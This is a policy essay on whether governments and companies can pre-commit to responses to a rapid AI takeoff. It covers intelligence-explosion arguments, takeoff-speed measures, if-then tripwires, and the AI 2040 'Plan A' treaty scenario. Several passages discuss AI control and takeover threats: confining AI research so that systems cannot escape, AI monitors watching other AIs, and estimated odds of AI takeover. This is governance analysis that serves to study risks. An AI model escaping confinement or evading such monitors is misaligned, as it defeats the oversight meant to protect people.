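# Whether strategies for a rapid AI takeoff can be fixed in advance

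## What a rapid takeoff is and what deciding in advance means

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether one will happen, how long it would last and how abruptly it would begin. The length matters because governments usually respond to a new technology through inquiries, legislation and negotiation with other states, which take years. Governments and companies could work out their response during a takeoff that lasted twenty years, but in one that lasted six months they would depend largely on what they had decided beforehand. How much they can decide in advance depends partly on what they try to decide and how firmly they commit to it.

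### From Good's argument to the intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design machines better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

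Good's argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. Each machine might need ten years to design the next, or each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress is slow. The argument also starts from a machine that beats people at everything, whereas the present concern starts earlier, with systems that match people at a single job, AI research.

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. This includes writing code, preparing data, launching and monitoring training runs, designing experiments and choosing which ideas get computing time. The more of this work AI systems do, the more each improvement speeds up the next. *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google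 makes searching the internet 10% faster. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working day searching, so they save about 0.05% of their time and the next improvement comes imperceptibly sooner. If Google's products did nearly all of the staff's work, the same 10% gain would make the staff close to 10% more productive, which would speed up the next round of improvement. Bostrom calls the point at which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement "crossover".

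*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the argument. Its 22 authors include university researchers and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce produces better systems, and those systems make the workforce larger or more able again.

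The workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). They put a human researcher's working day at about 500,000 tokens, which makes OpenAI's capacity equivalent to 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the second figure is wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that a system as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which may not be true. The 20 million researchers would also do less than 20 million times the work of one, because they would duplicate each other's efforts and wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

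AI can improve through better hardware or better software. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while making an improved chip requires building factories, which takes years. Most of the recent discussion therefore concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms and data without more or better chips.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called these "optimization power" and "recalcitrance", and wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the first divided by the second. Economists' models express the same relationship as a number that researchers can try to estimate, the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, automated research speeds up. At exactly 1 it holds steady, and below 1 it slows down, because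 good ideas become scarce faster than the workforce grows. Even if r is above 1, a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and long training runs could each hold progress back.

### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and radical superintelligence. As Daniel Kokotajlo describes the categories for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Duration is a natural measure for planning because it limits which responses are feasible, but the start and end of a takeoff are both hard to date. AI systems already exceed people at some tasks while failing at others that people find routine, so "human-level" may never correspond to a particular month.

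In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be unprecedented. The takeoff would be slow, for example, if output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and again during 2035, but fast if output grew by a few per cent a year until 2034 and then doubled during 2035. The test is about warning, because in a slow takeoff weaker AI has already transformed the economy by the time the strongest systems arrive, whereas in a fast one they arrive in a world that still looks ordinary.

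Kokotajlo checked whether anything like Christiano's fast case had happened before by looking for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Output estimates for those millennia are sparse, so the two cases are weak evidence. The industrial revolution is a more useful case, and it was slow by this standard.

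The two measures can disagree about the same events. If AI pushed world economic growth to 19% a year for four years, and one laboratory's systems then went from human level to far beyond it in five months, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test and moderate by Bostrom's scale. A legislature would have had five months to deal with the part that mattered most. A set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff speed (how quickly AI improves) from impact takeoff speed (how quickly its effect on the world grows). Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses a measure with firmer endpoints, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them.

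The blog Astral Codex Ten explains why Davidson also had doubts about the word "slow". In a gradual takeoff, early, mediocre systems already help with research, so AI at any given date is further along than it would be if nothing happened until a sudden breakthrough. A "slow" takeoff can therefore bring powerful AI sooner. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* warns that people will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

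In recent work, a "fast" takeoff usually means one that lasts months or less, too short for ordinary lawmaking to respond. One reason is technical. Bostrom's minutes-to-days category suits a program that improves by rewriting its own code, but companies now build AI systems through training runs that can last three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, and through experiments that occupy large numbers of chips. Companies can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, so a takeoff could take less than three months, but one lasting a few hours would have to avoid nearly all of this training and experimentation. The other reason is political. Bostrom's "months or years" category includes both takeoffs that leave time to legislate and takeoffs that don't. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws the line at change that comes too quickly for institutions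 to deliberate at length or learn by slow trial and error.

### What people can fix beforehand

A pre-committed strategy is a course of action, or a rule for choosing one, that people fix before the situation it is meant for arises. Towns on rivers routinely do this for floods. A council preparing in dry weather can fix three different things.

One is a full course of action, in which the council writes down the whole sequence: residents of the low streets leave by the north road for the school, crews open the relief channel in the third hour, the electricity company cuts the supply in the fifth, and residents return after an inspection. Nobody then has to argue about what to do during the emergency. But the plan is based on the flood the councillors had in mind, and if the water comes from the north, residents who follow the plan will go into the flood. The equivalent for AI is an agreement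 made now on what states and companies will do throughout a takeoff, such as where development stops, who inspects, and on what terms it resumes.

The council could instead adopt a rule that people in the low streets must evacuate when the gauge at the bridge reads four metres, and leave its other decisions open. The rule needs a gauge that measures the right thing, someone to read it at any hour, and a mark low enough to leave people time to get out. In AI policy, such a rule is called an if-then commitment, a promise or law of the form "if a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place". The capability or measurement that triggers it is the tripwire. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's tripwire for automated research as the point at which the company's AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic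 plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

Or the council can build a capacity to act and leave open when to use it. It buys boats and sandbags, lists the residents who cannot walk, and gives the mayor the legal power to order an evacuation. This costs money in every year that the river stays low, and on the night itself someone still has to decide. Chan and colleagues propose several capacities of this kind, among them ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres, and tools for verifying compliance with pacing agreements that governments may one day make. (Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, especially of automated research.)

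Full plans, rules and capacities overlap in practice. A rule to evacuate is useless without boats, and most full plans contain rules. They differ in how much the council has to know before a flood. To write a full plan, it must foresee how the flood will unfold. To choose the water level that triggers an evacuation, it only needs to know what four metres of water would do to the low streets. To buy boats, it only needs to suspect that people may one day have to leave. Chan and colleagues want preparations in place early and activated as evidence comes in, which means building capacities now and setting at least some of the triggers later.

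### How firmly they can fix it

The same four-metre rule can bind loosely or tightly, depending on who would have to agree before anyone could drop it.

| Form | In the flood town | How someone gets out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | The mayor tells a newspaper that she will evacuate at four metres | She changes her mind and puts up with the embarrassment |
| Published company policy | A riverside factory posts its own rule for shutting down | The managers post a new version |
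| Contract | The town pays a bus company to keep twenty buses ready | The company pays damages, or both sides agree to cancel |
| Law | The national parliament requires evacuation at four metres | Parliament amends the law, or officials fail to enforce it |
| Treaty | The country upstream promises to hold back water behind its dam | Its government withdraws or cheats, and takes whatever its neighbours do in return |

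The table only roughly orders the forms from least to most firm. A treaty has no police force to enforce it and may bind a government less than its own statutes do, but the town's parliament cannot pass a law that governs a dam in another country. A company can easily rewrite its policy, but it can make the policy harder to abandon unnoticed by letting outsiders look inside the company. Anthropic's tripwire is company policy. When Anthropic stated in August 2026 that its models had not reached the tripwire, it gave METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, eleven weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

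A binding commitment can also require very little. The law already requires some companies to report on AI, but Chan and colleagues find that the current mandatory frameworks either cover companies' internal use of AI for research inadequately or don't specify which indicators to report. And some capacities last without a promise to keep them. A council that loses interest in floods can repeal its evacuation rule in an evening, but the levee it built will remain.

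### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, Chan and colleagues report, but people still direct the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes humans as "still central to AI development", even though AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) finish nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, David Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could find an innovation to match a recent human-made training technique that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains. The strongest evidence on the other side is METR's estimate, reported by Rodriguez, that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with most of the speed-up due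 to AI. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders cannot check the share due to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Even a doubling would fall short of a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips, and nobody has publicly shown one. In June, Anthropic wrote of AI that designs its own successors, "We are not there yet" (*When AI builds itself*). In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close to it.

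## Why the response might have to be settled beforehand

Carl Shulman made an early case for acting before a takeoff, when no AI system could yet have started one. He was then working at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discusses a process that would be too fast for people to supervise or deliberate about at length. Some authors wanted governments to slow AI research so that there would be time to make the machines safe. Others replied that competing countries would never all hold back, and pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far that comparison holds.

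Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI by treaty than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and a country that was years behind could still deter the leader once it had a bomb. If a takeoff packed many generations of technology into a few months, a country a few months behind might never get that chance. States can punish a government after catching it breaking a nuclear agreement, but a government that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. So inspectors would have to start work before the takeoff began. Shulman and Armstrong expected this to require very intrusive monitoring of researchers and computers. AI companies have since come to depend on large data centres, so their research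 is easier to find than seemed likely in 2011.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argued more generally that if a technology makes disastrous failures of international coordination more likely, governments have more reason to build the means of coordinating. They added that governments can practise on the global problems they already have.

Some of the people building the technology now make a similar case. Chan wrote the 2026 paper on automated AI research with a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare in advance, and they set out three priorities. The first is visibility. Companies would report how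 much of their research is done by AI systems and how fast those systems are improving, and auditors might work inside the companies. The second is the ability to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, for instance through safety conditions on further development or a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. The third is adaptation, which covers emergency plans for job losses, international conflict and loss of control over AI, and medical defences against engineered diseases.

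The list of authors shows that some people with access to the companies' internal results take the possibility seriously, but it does not commit their employers to any of the proposals. The case combines several arguments, which fail in different circumstances and are easier to judge separately.

### Progress could outrun lawmaking

Chan and colleagues calculate that a year of progress at today's pace would eventually take about five weeks if automated research accelerated as past data suggest and nothing else held it back. The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI from a major jurisdiction, illustrates what that would mean for a legislature. The table converts the length of each stage of the Act's history into years of progress, at five weeks per year.

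| Stage | Dates | Time taken | Progress at the five-week rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the European Commission's proposal to entry into force | 21 April 2021 to 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | 34 years |
| From entry into force to the first duties on makers of general-purpose models | 1 August 2024 to 2 August 2025 | 1 year | 10½ years |
| From those duties to the Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 | 1 year | 10½ years |
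| Whole process | 21 April 2021 to 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 55 years |

AI would not advance by 55 years' worth in that time, because software improvements would run into physical limits first. But even ordinary progress caused trouble for the Act. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators added a chapter on such models to the Act during the negotiations. At the five-week rate, they would have faced changes on that scale repeatedly before finishing a text.

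Forethought also illustrates the mismatch by imagining that all the technology of the past century had arrived on schedule, but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had to make the same decisions about nuclear weapons, antibiotics and computers in a tenth of the time.

The comparison with the AI Act is too pessimistic in two respects. On the same calculation, research would speed up to the five-week rate over about a year and a half once AI systems took it over, which gives lawmakers some time at speeds closer to today's. Legislatures can also move much faster than the European Union did. The United States enacted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the five-week rate, 45 days would still contain about fifteen months of AI progress, but a parliament could plainly take some action in that time.

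Even in an emergency, some delays remain. Forethought notes that an advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the American drug regulator must give at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. International agreements can take far longer. The 1991 START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal for a treaty against superintelligent AI. So the argument for deciding in advance because time will be short is strongest for treaties and rules with fixed procedures, and weaker for decisions that one government can make alone under its existing powers.

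### Some opportunities would close before better AI could help

Slow governments might not matter if AI could solve the problems it created. On this view, the only thing worth working on in advance is alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Other preparation would not help if alignment failed, and would be unnecessary if it succeeded, because people could hand the remaining problems to an aligned superintelligent system.

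In their paper for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept part of this. A laboratory that spends the next few years searching for new drugs by hand may find that AI soon makes the effort redundant. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology, and on technology that reshapes people's preferences, until later, because both will probably arrive late in a takeoff, when capable AI can help.

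Other problems would arrive before AI was good enough to help solve them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country or an AI company. The superintelligent system that came afterwards would then belong to that group, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI could also distort public debate before anyone had AI good enough to repair the damage. People could postpone some problems instead of solving them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being, so that humanity could decide how to govern space later, with better advice.

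The chance to deal with a problem may come well before the problem does. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so work that began only when a dangerous capability appeared would finish too late. Politicians serve terms of several years, so the people in office when a takeoff begins will probably still be there for much of it, with whatever understanding of AI they already have. AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for them, but Forethought expects most of that influence to disappear once AI systems can do the researchers' jobs.

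Some bargains also depend on uncertainty about who will win. Suppose that China has a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence first and the United States an 80% chance, and that the winner would take everything. The two could agree now that, whoever wins, China will get 20% of the resulting power and resources and the United States 80%. On average each side gets what it would have got from the race, but neither can end up with nothing. If the total is enormous, either side should prefer its certain share, because the first fifth of such wealth is worth far more to a country than the last. They have to make this deal before the race is over, because afterwards the winner has everything and gains nothing by sharing.

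The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer which people could seize control, they will have a reason to oppose such a restriction and more power to do so.

These bargains need more agreement than the simple example suggests. If China put its own chances at 60% and the United States put its own at 90%, the two would expect 150% of the prize between them, and a deal would depend on how much each disliked the gamble. The winner would also have to keep its promise after doing so had stopped being in its interest. It is also uncertain which problems are urgent and which can wait, because that depends on the order in which technologies arrive. If trustworthy AI advisers came well before AI that could help someone seize power, governments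 could safely leave more until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that most of what a takeoff brings might be technologies nobody has yet imagined. That uncertainty affects plans for particular inventions more than it affects the point about lead times, because a safeguard that takes four years to build has to be started four years before it is needed, whatever it protects against.

### People in a hurry make worse decisions

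Governments that manage to act during a takeoff might still act badly. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days. Forethought calculates that it would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations as attorney general, believed that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within a day, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

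Measures that a government takes in a hurry can also outlast the emergency. Congress set sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. A takeoff would also give an opening to anyone who wanted emergency powers for other reasons. A president could halt AI research at every company except one run by an ally and call it a safety measure, and few people outside the industry could tell whether the danger was real. If the law already said who could order a halt, on what evidence and for how long, the president would at least have to break a public rule to do this.

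But early rules can also serve special interests. Companies have more time to lobby when nothing urgent is happening, and fewer voters are paying attention. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider building certain mechanisms now, but they warn that a poorly designed mechanism would allow abuses such as favouring a particular company. A power to pause research could pass to a government that its designers would never have trusted with it.

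Kennedy's remark also supports a narrower conclusion, that leaders should have time during a crisis, which they could get by slowing the research down. He valued the days in which he and his colleagues could argue with the facts in front of them, and a decision written a year earlier would have lacked those facts. His experience supports fixing the decision beforehand only if slowing down proves impossible.

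### Rivals can coordinate on a plan they have already seen

Even a government that could decide quickly and well would have to consider how other countries might interpret its decision. Chan and colleagues suggest confining some automated research to networks with no outside connection, so that AI systems cannot escape. If the United States suddenly did this at its largest data centres, China might see it as a sensible precaution or as the start of a secret attempt to gain a decisive military lead. If China suspected a secret attempt, it would have a reason to attack the data centres before the United States gained that lead. If both governments had announced years earlier that they would isolate such research at a certain stage, the same move would have been routine.

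This is why Chan and colleagues want states to make clear how deterrence would apply around an intelligence explosion. They propose that countries share reports of AI incidents, rehearse a takeoff in war games, and negotiate formal agreements. Forethought suggests agreeing in advance on a marker for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Each step towards that point may look modest, so without a marker governments might never agree that something serious had begun.

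A published plan helps only if rivals believe it and would prefer a coordinated outcome to a race. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that more openness always makes things safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each free to skimp on safety in order to finish sooner. The danger could rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them, and it also rose when teams had more information. For example, a laboratory that thinks it is comfortably ahead might take its time over safety tests, but if it discovers that a rival is two weeks behind, it has a reason to skip some of them.

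The result matters for plans tied to a capability, because everyone has to know roughly how close each laboratory is to that capability before they can follow such a plan together. But the teams in the model are racing with no agreement to restrain them. The model is therefore a reason not to publish capabilities while the race continues, and it applies less to rivals who have accepted limits and can check each other's compliance.

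### Preparing does not settle how firmly to commit

A government could accept these arguments and still not know which commitments to make. Slow lawmaking is a reason to pass laws before a takeoff begins, but it doesn't determine whether those laws should let a regulator halt a training run or require a halt at a specified capability. Safeguards that take years to build need money and an early start, but a government can build them without committing to how it will use them.

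An agreement to share the gains from superintelligence has no value to the losing side unless the winner has to honour it. A plan meant to shape rivals' expectations can be less strictly binding. Rivals have to find it credible, which takes more than announcing it, but it can still allow for revision. The case for binding is therefore strongest where one party would otherwise have a reason to change its mind at another's expense, and weaker where the main difficulty is that nobody yet knows what the right action will be.

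MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. They argue that much of this preparation would waste little if no intelligence explosion came. Insurance commits the householder to paying a premium, but not to a particular response to a fire. Forethought likewise favours measures that improve decisions in general or look good across many possible futures, and urges people to stay ready to change their minds, even about fundamentals. A detailed commitment may require giving up some of that freedom in exchange for greater certainty about what others will do.

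## Agreeing the whole course now by treaty, ban or threat

Some people who expect a fast takeoff would give up much of that freedom. They want the leading powers to decide together, before the takeoff begins, when companies stop, who inspects them, and on what terms they carry on. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offers one reason in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He argues that governments cannot regulate AI or react to it well unless they know what outcome they want, and he thinks almost nobody in politics can describe a good one. He also repeats the economist Milton Friedman's point that real political change comes during crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

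The measures also depend on one another, which makes it risky to adopt them one at a time. Suppose the United States and China agreed to slow AI research and left the other measures for later. Factories would keep making chips, and if the agreement collapsed after five years, both countries would resume the race with far more computing power than before. To prevent that, they would need to know where the new chips were and have a way to get rid of them. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published.

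### Plan A

The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit run by Kokotajlo. His colleague Thomas Larsen led the writing. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast an uncontrolled race that ended in human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. *AI 2040* recommends a different course, Plan A, and narrates it year by year. The authors do not expect governments to adopt Plan A, but the later events in the story are their predictions of what would happen if governments did.

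In the timetable Hamamoto (2026) gives in *What Is AI 2040?*, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes that the US and China end their race, and China accepts. Alexander explains that the authors find this believable because China shares American worries about social disruption and uncontrollable AI. China is also behind, so an enforced tie would suit it better than the likely result of the race.

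During 2029 companies stop training new models but may still run the ones they have. Each country fits the other's data centres with devices that would reveal any new training. Without the deal, companies would have fully automated AI R&D in 2030, so the pause comes shortly before the authors expect an intelligence explosion to begin. Research restarts in 2030 under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they stop raising it for about five years.

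The plan sets aside those five years for alignment. Vast numbers of expert-level AI systems work on the problem in guarded data centres, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. The network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. This confinement would not hold a superintelligence, so the plan sets the ceiling below that level. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems are aligned, regulators begin to lift the ceiling. Governments also give aligned AI systems final control over the most dangerous powers, so that a system could refuse a leader's unjustified order to launch nuclear weapons. If researchers have not solved alignment by then, Rodriguez and Cox report, the pause can continue indefinitely. The plan therefore fixes the point at which development stops more firmly than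 the date it resumes.

From 2030 companies also publish nearly everything about how they train their models. They keep customers' conversations private. They also keep the finished models private, because criminals could strip out the safeguards and a secret project could use the models to catch up. Publication lets rivals and auditors spot dangerous methods early. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* says, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publication also makes it hard to train a model to be secretly loyal to a chief executive or a president, and it lets dozens of companies copy the leaders' methods and catch up.

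A company gains less from inventing a better algorithm if it has to publish it. The paper counts this as an advantage because it would rather AI improved through more chips. Governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm that has spread. That is also a reason to worry about publication, since governments could not reverse it if the deal failed. Anyone running a secret project would also get the leaders' methods without having to develop them.

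### Inspection and the threat behind it

In the scenario, the two governments expect each other to cheat, so they start by counting chips. They count in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 units declare them first, and within a year inspectors account for every company that holds more than about 2,800. By the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Alexander gives a similar figure, 1.5%.

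By the scenario's numbers, 1% of the world's computing power would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for a serious secret project. These chips would matter less each year as legal computing power grew. By 2034 the world would have 60 billion H100-equivalents, and the hidden chips would make up about one part in 21,000. Alexander reports the authors' estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn its chips into a decisive advantage.

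Inspectors would need equipment that does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. They could install special-purpose hardware there and build a shared facility that both sides trust to check computations without exposing secrets. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years to develop. On either estimate, engineers would have to start well before the presidents signed an agreement.

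The growth in legal chips creates the problem that Kokotajlo raised. *AI 2040* proposes mutually assured compute destruction as the answer, in a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where each is exposed to the rival's army. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces will try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China will destroy its chips before they can. In Mongolia the roles are reversed. Both countries lose what the deal allowed them to build and return roughly to where they stood in 2029. The arrangement fails if either government hesitates, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the surviving chips would then make the next takeoff much faster.

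Alexander also explains why the authors do not propose holding the ceiling down for fifty years. Arms control agreements break down. START and its successor lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the successor in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Secret projects would eventually make progress. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university laboratory could train a dangerous system, and inspectors could not watch every laboratory. So the authors think the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

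### The takeoff that Plan A assumes

Plan A makes most sense if automating research would make it speed up very quickly. In the version of the story without a deal, AI companies do software research five times as fast as today in early 2030 and 10,000 times as fast a year later. If research would only double in speed, governments would have little reason to put their data centres in Mongolia, because they could watch what happened and legislate as usual.

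Enforcement also depends on the acceleration needing a great many chips. Inspectors can find a data centre with its own power station, but they would miss a new kind of AI that improved itself on a few hundred processors. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the scenario's forecasting model replied that breakthroughs that work on far less computing power than the leaders use have been rare. If so, one is unlikely in any given year, but more likely to happen at some point during a ten-year pause.

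Governments must also be able to hold AI at expert level safely. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from outperforming the top experts in every field to superintelligence in only two months. The governments would stop very close to the point they most fear and stay there for five years, with help from systems they did not yet trust.

Kokotajlo's own median estimate for the full automation of AI R&D is the end of 2028, but the deal in the story comes in 2029. If he is right, a government that followed the published timetable would open negotiations after the takeoff had begun. The authors chose the dates to make the story concrete, and they want something like Plan A much sooner.

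A plan for the whole course also has to cover everything else the takeoff changes. In the scenario, expert-level AI does most jobs, and the United States pays each adult a "citizen's dividend" out of fees for chips and robots. Alexander described it in July as starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto found that by October the scenario had it starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching about $1 million in 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that an economy could realistically grow by 50% in a single year, as it does in the scenario in 2032. The authors say they are unsure of these numbers and confident only of the general direction. A treaty could still set up a dividend without naming the amount, so this uncertainty is a smaller problem for the plan than for the story.

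### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wrote a story because it thinks most AI policies fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny, in which someone who proposes a policy describes in detail a plausible world where it succeeds. If the policy is weak, the writer reaches a step they cannot make believable or discovers a side effect they had not considered. A proposal to track all AI chips may sound complete until its supporter has to describe what happens when a smuggler refuses to cooperate. The project's answer is to offer cash and a legal amnesty.

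On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, Kokotajlo said he partly regretted that almost nothing important happens in American law in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules would probably come first and would make the deal easier to get. He could see what he would change because the story had set out the order of events explicitly.

The test has a large gap, which Alexander acknowledges. The writers decided that the United States would make good choices in the story, while every other country behaves as they think it really would. They worked hard to explain why China would sign. They expect the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly, but in the story that opposition fails. The exercise therefore tests whether Plan A would work if a president chose it, but not whether a president would choose it.

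A detailed story can also persuade people for the wrong reasons, because each added detail makes it more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written. The authors compare their exercise to the American military's planning for a war over Taiwan, where officers learn which supplies run out first without believing that any one war game is accurate. They also quote Eisenhower: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." This motto is odd for people who want a course settled in advance, and it suggests that they would keep the main commitments and expect to rewrite the rest. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that Plan A in practice would resemble the wartime contacts between Washington and Moscow, with hundreds of officials in constant touch, more than a treaty that leaders sign before going home.

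### How the authors rank the alternatives

The scenario includes four other courses that the United States could take. In Plan B, it sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the extra lead time on safety. In Plan C, the leading American company spends some of its lead on safety, and in a variant, C+, the government slows American companies through regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety. Plan S is an indefinite halt.

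Eli Lifland, one of the authors, scored most of these plans assuming the United States attempts each from early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates and the range of odds that five of the authors give for each plan happening. "AI takeover" here means AI systems with goals nobody intended seize control.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
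|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1½ years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | about 1 year | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the individual numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. Rodriguez and Cox put the odds of Plan A or something like it somewhat higher, at 5 to 20%. Even Plan B's score may be too high, because the authors fear that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

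The authors disagree widely about the dangers of a short slowdown. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20%. The authors' estimates for Plan A run from 19 to 30%. The two sets of numbers are only roughly comparable because they come from different exercises. Still, someone who shared Greenblatt's view of Plan C would expect a treaty with China to add little protection against AI takeover, and would need other reasons to want one, such as preventing a war or stopping one company from controlling the strongest AI.

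### A long or open-ended ban

Plan S has no score in Lifland's table, but the authors say it might be better than Plan A. In their version, a new president tells the world that nobody should build a god, and China agrees to a global moratorium. Governments track most AI chips and ban research into better algorithms. Companies keep selling access to existing models, and because training no longer uses chips, the amount of AI available to customers roughly doubles. Secret projects start, but AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress falls to a tenth of its former speed or less.

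The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute when Shulman worked there in 2009, argues for a ban of this type. Its researchers propose an international agreement that would stop anyone from developing superintelligence until people can do so safely. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would surrender its lead, inspectors might leak commercial and military secrets, investors would lose money, and some governments might abuse the new powers of surveillance and control. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

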